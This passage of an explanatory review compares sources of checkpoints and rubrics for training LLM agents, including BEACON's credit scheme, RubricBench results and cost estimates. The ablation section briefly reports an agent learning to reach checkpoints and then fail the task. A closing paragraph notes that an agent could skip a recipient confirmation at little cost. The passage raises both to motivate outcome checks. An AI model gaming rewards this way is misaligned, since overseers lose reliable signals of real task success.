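The annotators also worked from the same instructions as GPT-4o, which makes the comparison fair as a test of extracting checkpoints but limits what people could contribute. The instructions require a single list of strictly necessary steps, so an annotator who wanted the agent to confirm a recipient's number had reason to leave that step out, and one who knew about the dialler had nowhere to record a second route. The result therefore doesn't show how well an agent would learn from people who were free to specify what they wanted. The paper doesn't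 report how many annotators there were or how well they knew the apps.

### Checkpoints from the environment's designer

Checkpoints can also come from the environment, instead of from annotators or writer models. An environment has to keep track of what has happened in it, and a training program can often read checkpoints from that record. BEACON, which Wang and colleagues used to reach 92.9% on long ALFWorld tasks, does this with a hand-designed detector. In ALFWorld, the detector matches patterns in the environment's replies, such as confirmation of a successful pick-up. In WebShop, it looks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a text environment for simulated experiments, sends its own signal when the agent completes a subgoal.

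BEACON cuts each attempt into segments, one ending at each checkpoint. A step in such a segment earns:

r = R × 0.95^d

Here R is the reward for the checkpoint and d is the number of steps left until the agent reaches it. Steps after the last checkpoint earn nothing. Each step's advantage then has two parts, which BEACON adds with equal weight:

advantage = outcome advantage + (r − segment average)

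The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO comparison of whole attempts. The segment average is the mean reward per step in that segment, across only the attempts that reached the same checkpoint. A late mistake therefore doesn't lower the segment-based part of the advantage for earlier steps. The method assumes that what follows a checkpoint depends only on the state the agent has reached, which is only roughly true if a slow start leaves the agent short of steps.

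In the twelve-step contact attempt, the agent takes five steps to open the new-contact form. If one other attempt opens it in two steps and R is 1, the average reward per step is 0.905 in the slow attempt and 0.975 in the fast one, so the segment average is 0.94.

| Step | Action | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swipe up on the home screen | 0.81 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Open the Contacts app | 0.86 | −0.08 |
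| 3 | Scroll down the list | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| 4 | Scroll back up | 0.95 | +0.01 |
| 5 | Tap the add button | 1.00 | +0.06 |

BEACON discourages opening the Contacts app and slightly encourages scrolling back up, because it credits steps by their distance from the checkpoint, not their usefulness. Attempts without the detour score better, which should correct this over many attempts. The comparison also leaves out attempts that never open the form. If only one attempt in a group opens it, the adjustments within that segment add up to zero, with the last steps gaining what the first ones lose.

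### BEACON's results and what they depend on

Wang and colleagues compared BEACON with GRPO and with GiGPO, which compares actions the agent took from the same state in different attempts. The table shows success rates in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 21.1 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.1 | 65.0 | 25.8 |
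| 1.5B, BEACON | 91.4 | 75.6 | 45.3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 | 49.1 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| 7B, BEACON | 94.5 | 79.7 | 64.3 |

BEACON scores highest in every comparison, though each figure comes from one training run and 128 test attempts. With the smaller model, BEACON succeeds in only about seven more attempts than GiGPO on ALFWorld. The gap on ScienceWorld is about 25 attempts, too large to attribute to the choice of test attempts. But ScienceWorld's designers supplied its checkpoints, and neither GRPO nor GiGPO used them.

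ADMIRE gained less than BEACON in the two environments that both studies used, ALFWorld and WebShop. Both studies trained the same 1.5B model with groups of eight attempts. Over GRPO with outcome reward, ADMIRE gained 2.3 points on ALFWorld and 7.0 on WebShop, while BEACON gained 18.6 and 18.8. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the step that reaches each checkpoint, BEACON's gains fell to 8.4 and 5.3 points. Much of its advantage over ADMIRE therefore seems to come from how it spreads credit over the steps leading to a checkpoint, rather than from better checkpoints. The two studies also differed in other settings, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

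Other variants show how much the checkpoints themselves matter.

| Version of BEACON, 1.5B model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Half the checkpoints missing at random | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Five random positions instead of checkpoints | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| No outcome advantage | 23.4 | 67.9 |

Cutting attempts at random places barely improved on GRPO, so the gains depend on cutting them at meaningful ones. But BEACON kept more than half of its gain with half the checkpoints missing, so model-written lists that omit some steps may still help. Without the outcome advantage, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. The agent learned to reach checkpoints and then fail the task, so even good checkpoints need to be combined with an outcome check.

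The detector requires someone who knows the environment, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work where subgoals are unclear or leave no verifiable change. A research report has no such changes to detect. On a phone, reading a recipient's number before sending a message leaves no change that a database query would find.

### How much of an expert's rubric a model recovers

When the environment offers no signals, either people or models have to write the checkpoints. Researchers have compared the two more for rubrics than for ordered checkpoint lists. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human verdict on which was better. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. Model judges then chose the better response with no rubric,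 with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the human-written one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Extra computation didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics of its own and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human criteria per task and 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

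Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria with the human ones, one by one. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method with the highest recall started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The paper calls these hallucinations, although some may have been valid points that the annotators left out.

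The missing criteria were often unstated requirements. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to notice that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3% over one that asked. On pairs about safety, judges using model-written rubrics were right 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% with human-written rubrics.

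These figures probably overstate the gap on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Three people also worked on each human rubric.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) used less selective material and still found only moderate agreement. Their system has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics, picks the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's, then adds and removes criteria. They scored responses from eight models with these rubrics and with expert ones. The rank correlation between the two resulting rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) averaged 0.36 across four benchmarks for a single draft and 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. Two experts working separately would also disagree somewhat, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target.

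Experts judge a model's rubric much more favorably when they only read it. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks on a five-point scale. Model-written rubrics scored 4.3 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6 and 4.5 for expert-designed ones. The models sometimes missed unusual conditions, such as a CAPTCHA that blocks the agent or a limit on how often it may send requests. A reader has to think of a missing criterion before marking a rubric down for it, so high ratings are weak evidence of coverage. The same applies to the human ratings of ADMIRE's lists.

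Models also write fewer criteria about what should be absent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria made up 22.5% of the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench but less than 9% of the model-generated rubrics they used in training. The two sets cover different questions, so authorship may explain only part of the difference.

### The effect on training

Poor coverage matters less in training than the judging results suggest, at least when the writer model has a good answer to work from. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, changing only the source of the reward. They then used the physicians' rubrics to score its answers to 1,000 other questions.

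| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, without one | 32.0% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |

The agent trained on rubrics from a model with a reference answer scored 1.1 points higher than the agent trained on physician-written rubrics. This lead is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better, but the test should have favoured the physicians' rubrics because it used the same kind. When the model had no reference answer, the agent trained on its rubrics scored 2.8 points lower than the agent trained on the physicians'.

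A successful demonstration serves as the reference answer for a checkpoint list. ADMIRE's writer model always has such a demonstration, so these results would lead us to expect its fixed lists to perform about as well as human-written ones, as they did with the 3B agent.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the condition missing from ADMIRE. Its method keeps a set of human-written criteria and has a model add to them during training. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current agent and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into new criteria. About eight of these remain after duplicates are removed.

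One example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The human-written rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. It gives full marks to an answer that also includes an irrelevant remark about solubility, and no extra credit to one that points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers can lead to criteria that address both the irrelevant remark and the reaction's specificity.

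This method improved results by up to 8% over training on the fixed human rubrics alone. It also scored higher on test questions that the researchers graded using only human criteria, so the agent wasn't just satisfying the added ones. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the rubric's existing criteria are correct, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad one.

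Together, the two training studies suggest that revision matters more than authorship in ADMIRE's result. But neither study involved agents that act over many steps, and a model revised the human rubrics, so the studies don't replace the missing test.

### Cost, upkeep and accountability

The time needed to write checkpoints by hand depends mostly on the number of tasks. If each criterion takes two minutes, writing five checkpoints for each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks would take about 19 hours, a trivial amount of work for a training project. The training sets that Rezaei and colleagues used contain 49,082 human-written criteria for 3,364 prompts, which would take more than 1,600 hours at the same rate. Expert time also costs more, and Tkachenko and colleagues note that such datasets can require hundreds of physicians or bankers.

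Revision is harder for people to sustain. ADMIRE draws four tasks per round and can revise the checkpoint list for each. Assuming one round per epoch, 200 epochs would mean up to 800 reviews. At five minutes each, these would take 67 hours, several times as long as writing the lists. A round also takes only about three minutes, so the phones would sit idle while people reviewed the lists. Reviewing every 50 epochs would be more practical but would leave outdated checkpoints in place for longer. A detector like BEACON's needs repair when the environment's messages or pages change, but not when the agent takes a new route that produces the same state changes.

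Human-written material can also be flawed. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry tasks of one benchmark because its expert rubrics had problems such as vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. They also found that the human-written example answers in HealthBench don't score highly on its expert rubrics.

Human authorship doesn't guarantee accountability either. ADMIRE's instructions told both annotators and GPT-4o not to include explanations. A developer can still ask an annotator why a step is on the list. GPT-4o would also give a plausible reason if asked later, but that may not be what led it to include the step. Whoever drafts a list, a named person should approve it and record why each requirement is there. This matters most for requirements that protect someone other than the user, such as a stranger who might otherwise receive a private address.

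### Choosing a source for each task

| Task | Suitable source |
|---|---|
| Simulators, and software with good tests | State changes that the environment's designer or a developer has defined |
| A small, stable set of app tasks with one sensible route | People, with a review when the app changes |
| Many app tasks with several routes and a reliable outcome check | A model that drafts and revises from successful demonstrations |
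| Research reports and medical advice | Experts for the essential criteria and serious errors, and a model for additions during training |
| Tasks that need permission or confirmation | People for the requirements, and a model for the route |

The last two rows are mixed designs, which can divide the work in several ways. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve a model's draft, which they expect to save a lot of time. This suits experts who can spot what is missing, but a polished draft may discourage them from looking. Having people write the requirements before they read the draft avoids that problem.

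Developers can also reuse human-written criteria for new tasks. *Health-SCORE* (2026) derives general criteria from human-written rubrics and uses them as a training reward. The trained models scored higher on the criteria experts had written for individual questions. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human rubrics for similar questions and gives them as examples to the model that writes new rubrics, which made its rubrics more like human ones. For phone tasks, a few dozen careful human-written checkpoint lists could be reused in either way, although neither study tested checkpoints.

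For the task of texting an address to the right Sofia Lopez, people would write two fixed requirements: the agent must open the contact's details and confirm the number, and it must send the message to that number. GPT-4o would write the other checkpoints, such as opening the messaging app and typing the address, and could revise them whenever the agent found a better way to do the task.

The confirmation should be in the outcome check as well as on the checkpoint list. In a group that includes a failed attempt, ADMIRE's outcome reward outweighs its checkpoint reward, so an agent that skips the confirmation and guesses the right contact would lose very little reward. If the outcome check also requires the confirmation to appear in the trajectory, that attempt counts as a failure, however GPT-4o changes the rest of the list.
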